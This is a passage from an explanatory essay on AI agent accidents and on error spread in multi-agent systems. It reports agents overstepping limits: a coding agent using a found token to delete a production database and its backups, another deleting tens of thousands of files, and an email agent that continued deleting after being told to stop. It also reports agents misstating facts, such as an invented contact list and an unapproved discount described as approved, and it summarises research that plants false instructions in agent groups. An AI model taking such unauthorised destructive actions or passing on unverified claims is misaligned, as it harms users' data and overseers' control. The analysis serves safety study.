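6. The backups that PocketOS kept at Railway disappeared with it.

According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds, counting only the final request and not the search for the token. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* gives nine seconds for the entire sequence.

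Reports also disagree about where the agent was working. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, writes that PocketOS used it on live infrastructure instead of limiting it to a test environment, while Crane says the task was in staging. Both are partly right, because the task was in staging but the token gave the agent access to production.

It is less clear why the request affected production data. The request named a volume but no environment. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier engineering post by Abdelwahab, shows code that looks up stored data by volume and environment together, which suggests that one volume number can cover data in several environments. A request with only the number might then affect all of them. Neither Crane nor Railway published logs that would confirm this.

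### What PocketOS got back

At first, the newest backup Crane could recover was three months old. He restored it, but it lacked every booking and new customer since then. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then contacted him, and Cooper's team restored the data within 30 minutes, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report that quotes both men. Cooper had already replied to Crane's first public message, saying that such a deletion should not be possible, so it is unclear why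 the recovery took so long to start.

PocketOS was without its recent data for about two days. The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, and Crane's post on Saturday describes it as "yesterday". Leib mistakenly puts the deletion on Saturday, and puts the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery with Monday's date, which may only reflect a different time zone.

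Abdelwahab says the customer is back with "all their data". Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete. No outsider checked this, and none of the accounts explains how PocketOS combined the recovered database with bookings its customers had entered into the old copy over the weekend.

It is also uncertain where the backups were stored. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups, and concludes that the backups were on the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, so Crane could not restore them. He also says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but neither he nor Cooper says which set the team used.

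### The agent's explanation of itself

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this reply a confession and treats it as proof of what went wrong.

The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it produced the deletion command. The model wrote it in response to a question that made clear something had gone badly wrong, and it could draw on the earlier commands and the written rules to compose a plausible account, whatever the real cause. Crane could check parts of the reply against a log, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation first, but no log could show that it "guessed".

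The reply also applies one of the rules it cites too broadly. That rule forbids destructive commands in Git, a program that records successive versions of files. The agent did not break the rule as written, because a request to a hosting company to delete a volume is not a Git command, but a sensible engineer would have seen that the same caution applied.

### Links that nobody had noticed

PocketOS had a reason for each of the connections that the agent used, but each allowed more than PocketOS had in mind.

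| Connection | Intended use | What it also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to the developer's files | Reading and editing code | Reading a token in an unrelated file |
| Token to Railway | Adding and removing web addresses | Deleting any volume in the account |
| Railway's programming interface to storage | Letting scripts manage storage | Deleting a volume at once, without the delay on Railway's website |
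| Volume to backups | Keeping copies for a recovery | Losing the copies, or the record of them, with the data |

The last row is a common-mode connection, because the data and the backups depended on the same volume or the same record of it. A diagram of PocketOS's systems would probably have shown staging and production as separate boxes and omitted the connection between them, which was a token in a forgotten file.

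Crane and Railway disagree about how much choice PocketOS had over the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. He concedes that the token creation process did not make these options obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. The two men also mean different things by a narrow token, since Railway's three types limit where the holder can act, while Crane also wanted limits on what the holder can do there.

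The missing delay is stranger, because Railway already had one on its website, where deleting a volume started a 48-hour grace period during which someone could cancel. The software also checked that the user was an administrator and emailed the other administrators. Railway had added this process because people delete things by mistake. In the code that Abdelwahab published, however, the function deletes the volume immediately if the request does not ask for a delay, or if information about the user or the change is missing. He does not say that the agent's request met either condition, but a reply on Railway's behalf in sungkhum's customer forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, confirms that the request used a command with no grace period.

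Knight Capital had a similar gap. After it moved the code that determined when its router should stop, an old function no longer had this check, but an order could still activate that function.

### Which change would have broken the chain

A token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the damage, because Railway's server would have refused the request. Limiting the token to one environment might not have helped, because PocketOS presumably used it for its public web addresses and so may have needed one that worked in production.

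With separate backups, Crane could have restored the data himself and lost only what had changed since the last copy, though the outage would still have happened. The backups would have needed their own record and their own login so that the same token could not delete them.

A confirmation step would have worked only if the agent could not complete it. Crane asks for such a step, but his first example is typing the volume's name, which an agent can do easily. Sending a message to someone's phone would be better, as long as they read it before approving. Someone who gets dozens of these messages a day may stop reading them.

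Railway chose delay. It extended the 48-hour grace period to the programming interface and also delayed the deletion of backups. This would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes and 48 hours is 288 times as long. A grace period does much less for data that people seldom use. Suppose the chance of noticing a deletion is the same in every hour, and people take m hours to notice on average. The probability that a grace period of W hours ends before anyone notices is

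e^(−W/m).

| Average time to notice | Chance that 48 hours pass first |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | practically zero |
| 12 hours | 2% |
| 1 day | 14% |
| 1 week | 75% |
| 30 days | 94% |

A booking system that customers use all day belongs in the top row, and an archive that an accountant opens once a month belongs in the bottom row. The archive needs a separate backup or a much longer grace period.

The ability to undo an action is a form of slack with unusually small drawbacks. The condition for Uber's braking pause, p < F/(F + D), applies here if p is the share of deletions that the owner wanted, F is the harm of losing data by mistake and D is the harm of keeping unwanted data for two more days. If F is 10,000 times D, the delay is worthwhile as long as more than about one deletion in 10,000 is a mistake. Only the permanent removal has to wait, so the agent can continue with other work. The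 main exceptions are data that somebody needs to destroy quickly, such as private information published by accident.

Railway's other recommendations are less convincing as remedies for this accident. Railway has a newer connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and Abdelwahab says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But an agent with that connection could still find an old token on the disk and use it, as the PocketOS agent did. Railway's Guardrails product lets administrators disable certain actions, but at the time of his post it covered only two, both concerning public network access, so it would not have stopped the deletion.

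### The files behind the junctions

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that he later deleted the post. The press reports all rely on that post, so their agreement on the technical details does not independently confirm them.

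The developer had given the agent 11 repairs to make to software for analysing old stock-options data. Ten went well, but the last required the agent to replace an old test copy of the files, called a mirror, with a fresh one and leave the originals alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*.

The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary Windows folder but points to another folder elsewhere on the computer, and these pointed to the developer's live files. A program that deletes a folder usually goes through each subfolder and removes what it finds. When it reaches a pointer, it should remove the pointer without following it. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote a Python deletion script that was supposed to do this, but the script guarded against symbolic links, a different kind of pointer.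 It followed the junctions and removed 55,550 files in total, more than 500 a second.

The script also damaged the developer's Git repository, which was on the same computer. Git's list of 7,221 file paths survived, but the stored contents and history did not, so he could see the files' names but no longer restore them. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out that a local repository is not an independent backup. The developer had no copy on another machine. None of the reports says whether he got his files back.

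In this accident, the developer had asked the agent to delete the old mirror, and the fault was an ordinary bug in the script. A confirmation prompt would not have helped, because he would have said yes to "Delete the old mirror?" Waiting 48 hours before running the script would not have helped either, because the live files would have worked normally until it ran. Railway's grace period helps because the volume becomes unavailable at once, so people notice while the data is still recoverable.

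A recycle bin that kept every deleted file would have helped, and so would a remote copy. The agent could also have listed the files before deleting them. A list of 55,550 files, for a mirror that should have held 7,332, would have been a clear warning. The developer could also have run the agent from an account with read-only access to the live files, which would have blocked the script whatever bugs it contained.

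### The Kiro disruption

Amazon disputes that AI caused a similar incident at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that AWS had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The Stack reported that the newspaper's sources were four Amazon employees.

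In its reply, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on, so it has the same effect here as PocketOS's token.

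Amazon's statement calls the interruption brief without giving its length, and neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. Silence about a detail does not confirm it, so flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, a critic's blog post, goes a little too far in arguing from these omissions that Amazon confirmed the core of the story while appearing to correct it. But Amazon did not deny that its AI tool was involved. It called the involvement a coincidence, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

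Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production. The review puts a second person and some delay between an engineer's tool and the live service. It would catch mistakes by both people and agents, so it fits Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's equally well.

### Model error or excessive access

There is a strong case for blaming access, because the same mistaken command would have failed with a narrower token or role. Backup specialists in a podcast episode listed on Poddtoppen say that the model in the PocketOS case did violate its instructions, but that it should never have had the access to do such damage. Abdelwahab's earlier post about people who accidentally destroy production systems indirectly supports this view, since he blamed their tools rather than their skill.

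Excessive permissions do little harm while the people who hold them rarely use them, but an agent may use them within minutes, so access alone does not explain why the accidents happened when they did. PocketOS's token had been able to delete the database since the token was created. A person fixing a login problem in staging would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a token and use it to delete a storage volume. Crane told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

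The two explanations describe different terms of the same product. If an agent takes N actions a year, a fraction e of them are destructive mistakes, and a fraction r of those mistakes reach something that nobody can restore, the expected number of serious accidents is

N × e × r.

In a hypothetical case, an agent takes 50,000 actions a year, makes one destructive mistake in 10,000 actions, and has a one-in-ten chance that a mistake reaches irreplaceable data. It would cause an average of 0.5 serious accidents a year, or one every two years. A model that makes half as many mistakes would halve this number, and so would permissions that expose half as much. This shows why Amazon's argument that the same thing could happen with any developer tool is incomplete. The argument addresses only r, the chance that a mistake reaches irreplaceable data. Whether an AI tool makes the accident more likely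 depends on N, the number of actions, and e, the rate of destructive mistakes. Amazon published neither for Kiro or for its engineers, so its claim of "coincidence" is unsupported.

Restricting access is still the better place to start. An administrator can read a list of permissions and know which requests a server will refuse, but she can only estimate a model's error rate, e, and the estimate may no longer hold when the supplier replaces the model. Written rules lower e by an unknown amount, while a server's refusal works regardless of what the model produces. Crane makes the same argument when he calls an agent's instructions advisory.

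Some tasks, however, require the access that makes them dangerous. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw manage her email, TechRadar reports. It had worked well on a small test inbox, but in her real one it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop. An agent must be able to remove messages to tidy an inbox, so an access token narrow enough to prevent this would also have prevented the work. Her email service could have kept the deleted messages for a while and limited how many the agent could remove before she checked the results.

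## Groups of AI agents: how the pattern of connections spreads errors

The agents that deleted those files and messages worked alone. Developers also build groups of agents that divide up a task. For instance, one agent plans a program, another writes it and a third reviews it. Each agent has its own instructions, and the agents exchange text. A mistake by one can reach every agent that reads its output, so the damage depends partly on which agents read which outputs.

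### How an output becomes a trusted input

A language model receives its instructions, the user's request and other agents' messages as text, and the text doesn't reliably show which statements anyone has checked. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes how an agent accepts another's mistaken output as valid and builds on it. According to the report, this is more likely when agents hand over work in ordinary prose instead of fixed forms, when they run on the same model, or when they lose track of the overall task, so that nothing compares the result with what the user wanted.

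Errors can also spread through a shared file. In mid-2025, agents from several companies were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and agents that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was none.

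Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured how often such errors get through in simulated office work, using ten recent models. In one task, a finance manager was personally inclined to support an 18 percent discount that the pricing committee had not approved. Agents summarised the meeting, updated the customer's record and wrote to the customer. In one run, the summary omitted that the discount still lacked approval, the record listed the request as reviewed, and the email described the discount as approved. The email misstated the status of the discount in 38 of 150 runs. Later steps caught 60 of the 96 errors that arose in handoffs.

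Another task had almost no such filtering. A specialist agent answered questions through a relay agent, and sometimes disclosed information that the person asking was not allowed to see. The relay passed on 70 of the 73 improper disclosures. The specialist could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but never did in 90 runs. An extra agent in the path acts as a check only if it has the information and instructions to check something.

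### Planting an error in six frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues tested how far a single error spreads in six software frameworks for running groups of agents (*From Spark to Fire*, March 2026). They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as infected if its output repeated or relied on the notice, but not if it rejected the notice.

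The frameworks connect their agents in three patterns. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, a central agent gives the others their tasks and collects the results. In a mesh, every agent reads the whole conversation.

| Framework | Pattern | Agents | Infected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
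| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

Several of these groups included a reviewer, but reviewers did not reliably stop the error. The pattern of connections mainly affected how fast the error spread. In a chain it moved one agent at a time, while in a star it reached most of the group as soon as the central agent adopted it.

The starting point mattered far more. The infection rate was 100 percent in both frameworks when the researchers planted the notice in the central agent of a star, but 9.7 percent in LangGraph and 15.9 percent in CrewAI when they planted it in an outer agent. If these rates are shares of all four agents, as in the table, a single infected agent would make the rate 25 percent. The lower rates would then mean that the notice often failed to infect even the agent that held it, perhaps because the central agent never gave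 that agent any work.

The 100 percent figures also depend on the notice being in an agent's standing instructions. Agents are supposed to follow these, so the test is more like a manager giving a team an outdated memo than a team member making a mistake. In a separate experiment, the researchers put a false claim into an ordinary message and checked whether it reached the group's final product. It rarely did, except in one combination of framework and task, where it got through in 47 percent of runs. When they added a phrase such as "per company policy", the claim got through in 85 to 100 percent of runs in five of the frameworks, but in only 32 to 52 percent in CrewAI. LangGraph and CrewAI both connect their agents in a star, so the pattern of connections cannot explain why their results differ.

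### A filter on the messages

Xie and colleagues kept the connections between agents unchanged and added a program that checks the messages they send each other. The program splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It forwards claims that the record supports and returns those it contradicts to the sender for rewriting. Its three modes differ in how they treat the remaining claims. The fastest forwards them with a warning label, the strictest looks up every one, and the middle mode looks up only those from influential agents.

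On average, the final product was free of the planted claim in 89 percent of runs in the fastest mode and 94 percent in the strictest, compared with about 2 percent without the program. But in LangGraph, the fastest mode kept the claim out in only 58 percent of runs when the claim cited company policy, and the strictest did so in 77 percent when the claim was presented as a security warning. The strictest mode also used nearly three times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) for each usable result.

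When the researchers turned off the step that blocks a message and sends it back, the success rate fell to 3 percent, even though the program was still checking claims. Two rival filters kept the claim out in more than three quarters of runs, but fewer than one run in six gave a usable result without it. The researchers built the reference collection their program consulted, so a company that has no reliable reference for its own work should expect a smaller benefit.

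### The threshold for growth

A short calculation shows how the pattern of connections affects whether an error grows. Let s be the probability that an agent has adopted the error. The adoption rate β is the chance that an infected agent's message infects a reader in one round, and the correction rate δ is the chance that an infected agent drops the error in one round. While few agents are infected,

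next s for an agent ≈ (1 − δ) × its own s + β × (the sum of s over the agents it reads).

The connection matrix records who reads whom, with a 1 for each link and a 0 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue, ρ, summarises the effect of the links. To find it, give each agent a positive number and replace that number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. For one set of proportions, this multiplies every agent's number by the same factor, and that factor is ρ. An error in those proportions is multiplied by 1 − δ + βρ in each round, so it grows if βρ is larger than δ, or

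(β/δ) × ρ > 1.

With five agents and two-way links, ρ is easy to work out by hand.

- If all five are connected, give each agent the number 1. Each reads four others, so every number becomes 4, and ρ = 4.
- In a star, let the central agent have h and the outer ones l. Then ρh = 4l and ρl = h, so ρ² = 4 and ρ = 2.
- In a chain, let the end agents have x, their neighbours y and the middle agent z. Then ρx = y, ρy = x + z and ρz = 2y. Multiplying the middle equation by ρ gives ρ²y = y + 2y, so ρ = √3, or about 1.73.

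Suppose β/δ is 0.3, for example with an adoption rate of 6 percent and a correction rate of 20 percent.

| Pattern | Links, out of 10 possible | ρ | 0.3 × ρ | Change in the error per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connected | 10 | 4 | 1.2 | Grows 4% |
| Star | 4 | 2 | 0.6 | Shrinks 8% |
| Chain | 4 | 1.73 | 0.52 | Shrinks 10% |

The ratio of 0.3 is roughly the number of times an infected agent passes the error along one link before correcting itself. In the fully connected group, each agent has four readers and infects 1.2 others on average, so the error grows. In the star, the central agent also infects 1.2 others, but each outer agent infects only 0.3. The error is therefore multiplied by 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 over two steps, or 0.6 per step, so it shrinks.

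The star and the chain both have a connection density (the share of possible links that exist) of 40 percent, but ρ is higher in the star because all its links meet at one agent. The difference grows with the number of agents. In a star of n agents, ρ is √(n − 1), so at the same ratio of 0.3 a star crosses the threshold at 13 agents. A two-way chain never crosses it at that ratio, because its ρ stays below 2 at any length.

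### What the threshold leaves out

The ratio of 0.3 is invented, and the measured ratios are much higher. Xie and colleagues estimated the two rates in a test with five agents and a random code word. For the fully connected group, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025, a ratio of about 15. At that ratio, an error grows even between two agents that read each other, so rearranging the links would not help. Agents have little reason to correct a meaningless code word, which partly explains the low δ. But the ratios were still about 5 and 2.6 in two groups that the researchers attacked with false claims.

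The filter greatly reduced β in these two groups, but the estimates of δ fell to zero, so the error was still growing according to the formula. Only 4 to 18 percent of agents were infected at the end, because growth was slow and the runs were short. For a task that takes a few rounds, how fast the error grows matters more than whether the group is above or below the threshold.

The formula also fails for one-way chains. If no agent's output ever returns to it, there is no feedback loop, so ρ is zero and the formula predicts that errors cannot grow, whatever the value of β. Yet the chains in the experiments were one-way, and errors reached nearly every agent. An error needed only three successful handoffs to reach the end, so it could do harm without sustaining itself. The value of 1.73 applies only if neighbours in the chain read each other's outputs.

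The model and the experiments also differ on central agents. In the model, an error in the central agent of a four-agent star has about 1.7 times the early effect of an error in an outer agent. In the experiments, the final infection rates differed by factors of 6 and 10. Early growth and final rates are different measures, but the model also assumes that β is the same on every link, while outer agents probably act on the central agent's instructions more readily than it acts on their reports.

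The model also assumes that β and δ stay constant throughout a task, that messages from different agents act independently, and that an agent adopts a claim either fully or not at all. In practice, an agent may accept part of a false claim or relax a rule because of it. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a theoretical heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

### When more links improve the answer

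A group with no links would be safest if measured by the threshold alone, but its agents could not correct each other. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) covers both correction and the spread of errors in one model.

The benefit comes from voting. Suppose each agent has its own answer, reads each neighbour's answer and adopts the majority answer. If every answer has a 65 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority of three answers is right 72 percent of the time, and the majority of five is right 76 percent of the time. To reach 90 percent, an agent needs 17 answers, including its own.

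The danger is the same kind of growth as before. Suppose that in a group of 32 agents, an agent that has adopted an error exposes each neighbour to it 0.12 times on average before correcting itself. The error grows if 0.12 × the share of exposures that lead to adoption × the number of neighbours is more than 1.

| Share of exposures that lead to adoption | Fewest neighbours for 90% accuracy | Most neighbours without growing errors | Range that meets both aims |
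|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16 | 31 (everyone) | 16 to 31 |
| 1 in 3 | 16 | 24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2 in 3 | 16 | 12 | None |

When agents accept errors too readily, no number of links between them makes the group both accurate and safe. The only solution is to make the agents harder to mislead or quicker to correct themselves.

The limit on neighbours is less sharp than it looks in the table. The researchers simulated the spread of errors 21,000 times across different settings. At an adoption share of 1 in 3, an error spread to at least seven of the 32 agents in 5 percent of runs when each agent had 16 neighbours. With 30 neighbours, which is above the limit, errors spread that far in only 20 percent of runs.

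Another version of the model gives each agent a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours. Doubling the number of neighbours then halves the strength of each link, so the threshold no longer depends on density. This assumption roughly fits people who have an hour a day to talk to colleagues, but not agents in a group chat, where every reader receives the whole message however many readers there are.

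Niu and colleagues then ran a test with six copies of xAI's model grok-4.3. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74 and 90 percent, and a neighbour sent it a false report with a stated reliability of 80 percent. On average, 0.67 neighbours accepted the false report when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four and 1.67 when each had five.

These figures are exactly a third of the number of neighbours, because two of the six private sources were less reliable than the report and the model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions. The test therefore confirms that the model can follow a rule and that more neighbours mean more exposures. As the researchers acknowledge, it provides little evidence about how errors spread when sources are not labelled with their reliability. In the 12 tasks they ran to the end, the error reached a fifth of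 the other agents when each agent had two neighbours, and a third when each had four or five.

### Small shocks and large ones

The threshold formula assumes that each message has its own chance of infecting a reader, so extra links can only increase the danger. Extra links have nearly the opposite effect if agents change state only when a large enough share of their neighbours has changed, as in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002). If that share is a quarter, one faulty neighbour is enough to change an agent with four neighbours, but an agent with 12 needs three.

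Large cascades in this model happen only at intermediate link densities, as *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* explains. Whitney writes in *Exploring Watts' Cascade Boundary* that a network with fewer than about one link per agent falls into separate pieces, so a cascade cannot spread from one to another, and that when there are very many links, most agents have too many stable neighbours for a few faulty ones to change them.

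Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) found in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* that dense links between banks make the financial system more stable when shocks are small, but spread the damage once shocks pass a certain size. The survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) calls this property "robust-yet-fragile".

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Ten banks each have 10 million in spare capital. One fails, and the banks connected to it share its loss equally. A bank fails if its share is more than its spare capital.

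| Loss at the first bank | Other banks that fail, with two separate groups of five | Other banks that fail, with all ten connected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 4 | 0 |
| 150 million | 4 | 9 |

With all ten banks connected, each can absorb its 5.6 million share of the smaller loss but not its 16.7 million share of the larger one. With separate groups, four more banks fail under either loss, but the other five are never at risk.

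The analogy between banks and AI agents is limited because banks divide a loss among themselves, while every agent that reads a false claim receives all of it. The analogy works better when agents vote. Suppose 11 agents read one another's answers and each adopts the majority answer. If four start with the wrong answer, all 11 are right after one round, but if seven start with it, all 11 are wrong, including the four that were right at first.

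Whether density helps a group of agents therefore depends on how they treat conflicting messages. The relay that passed on improper disclosures needed only one source, but research cited by Reid and colleagues has found that language models tend to move towards the apparent majority view. Real groups probably do some of both, so neither model alone is enough to determine how many links are best.

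Too few links also cause failures. A one-way chain stops if any agent stops, and a star stops if its centre does, while a fully connected group can lose any one agent and still communicate. Ma and colleagues also found groups that bypassed an agent they needed. In 149 of 240 runs, a contract went to a reviewer that had no access to the policy documents needed to judge it, and the agents were then less likely to find the decisive flaw.

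In another task, several customer-service agents could each pay compensation up to their own limit, but their combined payments to a customer had to stay under a company-wide cap. The combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. The agents could look up earlier payments, but they did so less often under pressure to perform. The cap coupled the agents whether or not they communicated, and checking earlier payments could have prevented the overspending.

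### Coupling through a shared model

Agents can also fail together when they have no links. If they run on the same language model, a question that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this monoculture collapse. They distinguish it from conformity, in which agents influence one another, because the shared fault comes from how developers set up the group. In their invented example, a bank uses five agents adapted from one model to detect fraud. Criminals find wording that the model misreads, so all five agents approve the fraudulent transactions, and the bank takes their agreement as a sign of confidence.

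In Perrow's terms, the model is a common-mode connection, like the remote staff that Waymo's taxis shared. The connection matrix does not include it, so if the agents never exchange a message, ρ is zero and the threshold formula indicates no danger.

Shared errors remove much of the benefit of voting. Suppose five agents are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. If all five always give the same answer, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, no better than a single agent. If they all give the same answer on half of the questions and err independently on the rest, the majority is right 87 percent of the time. Adding more agents could not raise this above 90 percent, because accuracy on the first half would stay at 80 percent.

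Using different models only partly protects against shared errors. According to Reid and colleagues, a study of more than 350 models found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. The rest may come from similar designs, overlapping training data and similar training methods across companies.

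A shared model also makes large shocks more likely. In the group of 11, independent agents that are each right 80 percent of the time will rarely start with six or more wrong answers. If the agents are copies of one model, all 11 may start with the same mistake, and reading one another's answers will then only confirm it.

### What the risk frameworks advise

The 2026 report by Reid and colleagues recommends measures for each part of the problem. The most basic is to ask whether the task needs autonomous agents, since a fixed sequence of steps may be enough. If it does, the report recommends that developers have agents hand over work in structured forms with required fields, so that a missing detail stops the process instead of leaving the next agent to guess. It also recommends checking the final result against the user's original request, recording the origin of shared files, and saving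 states that developers can return to after an error. A record of origins might have helped in the AI Village, because it would have shown that the empty file came from an agent that was looking for the list.

For groups that vote, the report suggests hiding the agents' answers from one another until each has given its own. This keeps a mistake from spreading between agents before their answers are counted. It takes almost no extra effort, but it doesn't prevent errors that come from a shared model. For those, the report recommends a mix of models and prompts, especially when one agent judges another's work. The AI Village already had a mix, but the invented list still spread. The 2025 report adds that maintaining different models takes resources and gives up the convenience of a standard one.

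Some evidence counts against the advice to use structured forms. In Ma and colleagues' discount task, agents most often first misstated the decision when filling in the status field of the customer's record. A form can force an agent to choose between "approved" and "rejected" when one manager is in favour but nothing has been decided. A required field is therefore useful only if it allows an honest answer, including "not yet decided".

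Ma and colleagues also tested repairs to the specific handoff that had failed. To prevent improper disclosures, they attached the original requester's permissions to the request, so that the specialist agent's answer could not exceed them. No improper disclosures occurred in 20 new runs. Across all five tasks, the targeted failure recurred in 3 of 100 new runs, all in the discount task. They tested only one model setup, and their audits found 30 other problems in the repaired workflows. Still, the results suggest that developers can make a group of agents safer without removing any links, if they know which link carried the error.

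## Rating how tightly an AI system is coupled

Ma and colleagues could repair their groups of agents because they had watched them fail and knew which handoff was responsible. An engineer about to switch on a new system has no failure to study, so she has to judge its connections beforehand. In 2021, Williams and Yampolskiy published a scheme for doing this, which rates a system on Perrow's two properties, coupling and complexity.

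### The 2021 scheme

The analyst decides what counts as the AI component and what counts as the system around it. She then lists the component's targets, at a wide variety of scales, and makes three estimates for each one:

- **Maximum damage.** She imagines that a human adversary has taken control of the component and is trying to do as much harm as possible.
- **Risk of a system accident.** She rates coupling and complexity and reads the risk from the table below.
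- **Potential damage to others.** She rates the energy in the system and the knowledge gap, which is how far the use of a technology has outrun people's understanding of it. A second table turns these into a grade of damage and the group at risk: operators, other staff and users, bystanders or future generations.

| Coupling | Linear | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
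| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

She also records the four conditions for timely intervention. She need only estimate delay to an order of magnitude, such as seconds or hours. She rates observability from 0 (a black box) to 5, and correctability from 0 (a fault that nobody can correct) to 5. Human attention is the time operators spend watching the system, or the time between checks if they don't watch it regularly.

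The ratings lead to recommendations. If the delay is very short and people either can't see the system well or rarely check it, the scheme recommends extra monitoring. If operators could neither correct a fault nor take the system offline, it recommends a backup that does not use AI. If the risk of a system accident is medium or higher, it recommends less complexity and more central control.

The table's risk ratings match the sum of two scores, one for coupling and one for complexity, each worth 0 points for low, 1 for medium or 2 for high. A total of 0 or 1 means low risk, 2 medium, 3 high and 4 catastrophic. A dam, which is tightly coupled but linear, therefore gets the same medium rating as a university, which is complex but loosely coupled. This fits Perrow's theory poorly, because he held that a system accident needs both tight coupling and complexity.

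### Different ratings for different targets

Williams and Yampolskiy rate three systems as examples: a Roomba robot vacuum; Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that users manipulated into producing hate speech; and HAL 9000, the fictional computer that controls a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and turns on its crew.

| System | Target | Coupling | Complexity | Accident risk | Maximum damage |
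|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Its movement around the home | Medium | Moderate | Medium | $200 |
| Vacuum | Cleanliness of the floor | Low | Linear | Low | $0 |
| Tay | Posts on Twitter | High | Complex | Catastrophic | Loss of reputation |
| HAL | Life support | High | Moderate | High | $10 billion and four lives |
| HAL | Navigation | Low | Moderate | Low | $10 billion and four lives |
| HAL | Relations with the crew | Medium | Complex | High | $5 billion |

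If the vacuum's software fails, the robot goes the wrong way within seconds, but the floor takes much longer to get dirty. HAL can change the air supply immediately, whereas the ship's manoeuvres take a long time and the crew plan them well in advance. An average coupling rating for the whole ship would not show this difference.

The organisation theorist Weick (1988), in *Loose Coupling*, described the same difficulty in organisations, which are both loose and tight because they are coupled on some dimensions and not others. He thought people liked this idea but "weren't sure what to do with it empirically". Rating each target separately is one way to apply the idea.

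The scheme records only one time delay per system, although the delay can differ between targets. HAL's delay is listed as "milliseconds", but its low rating for navigation depends on a long delay. Recording a delay for each target would fix this.

Correctability also needs splitting into how easily people can stop a system and how easily they can undo its harm. Tay scores only 2 out of 5, although Williams and Yampolskiy say that switching it off had no practical downside, which by their definition should mean a high score. The low score makes more sense if correcting a fault includes undoing the harm, since Microsoft could stop the bot but could not make people forget its posts.

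The chemical plant shows how ratings can change along a single chain. Williams and Yampolskiy list its targets without rating them. Suppose that the valve lets coolant into a reactor. Plausible ratings would be:

| Target | Delay | Coupling | Complexity | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software signal | Milliseconds | High | Linear | Medium |
| Electrical signal | Milliseconds | High | Linear | Medium |
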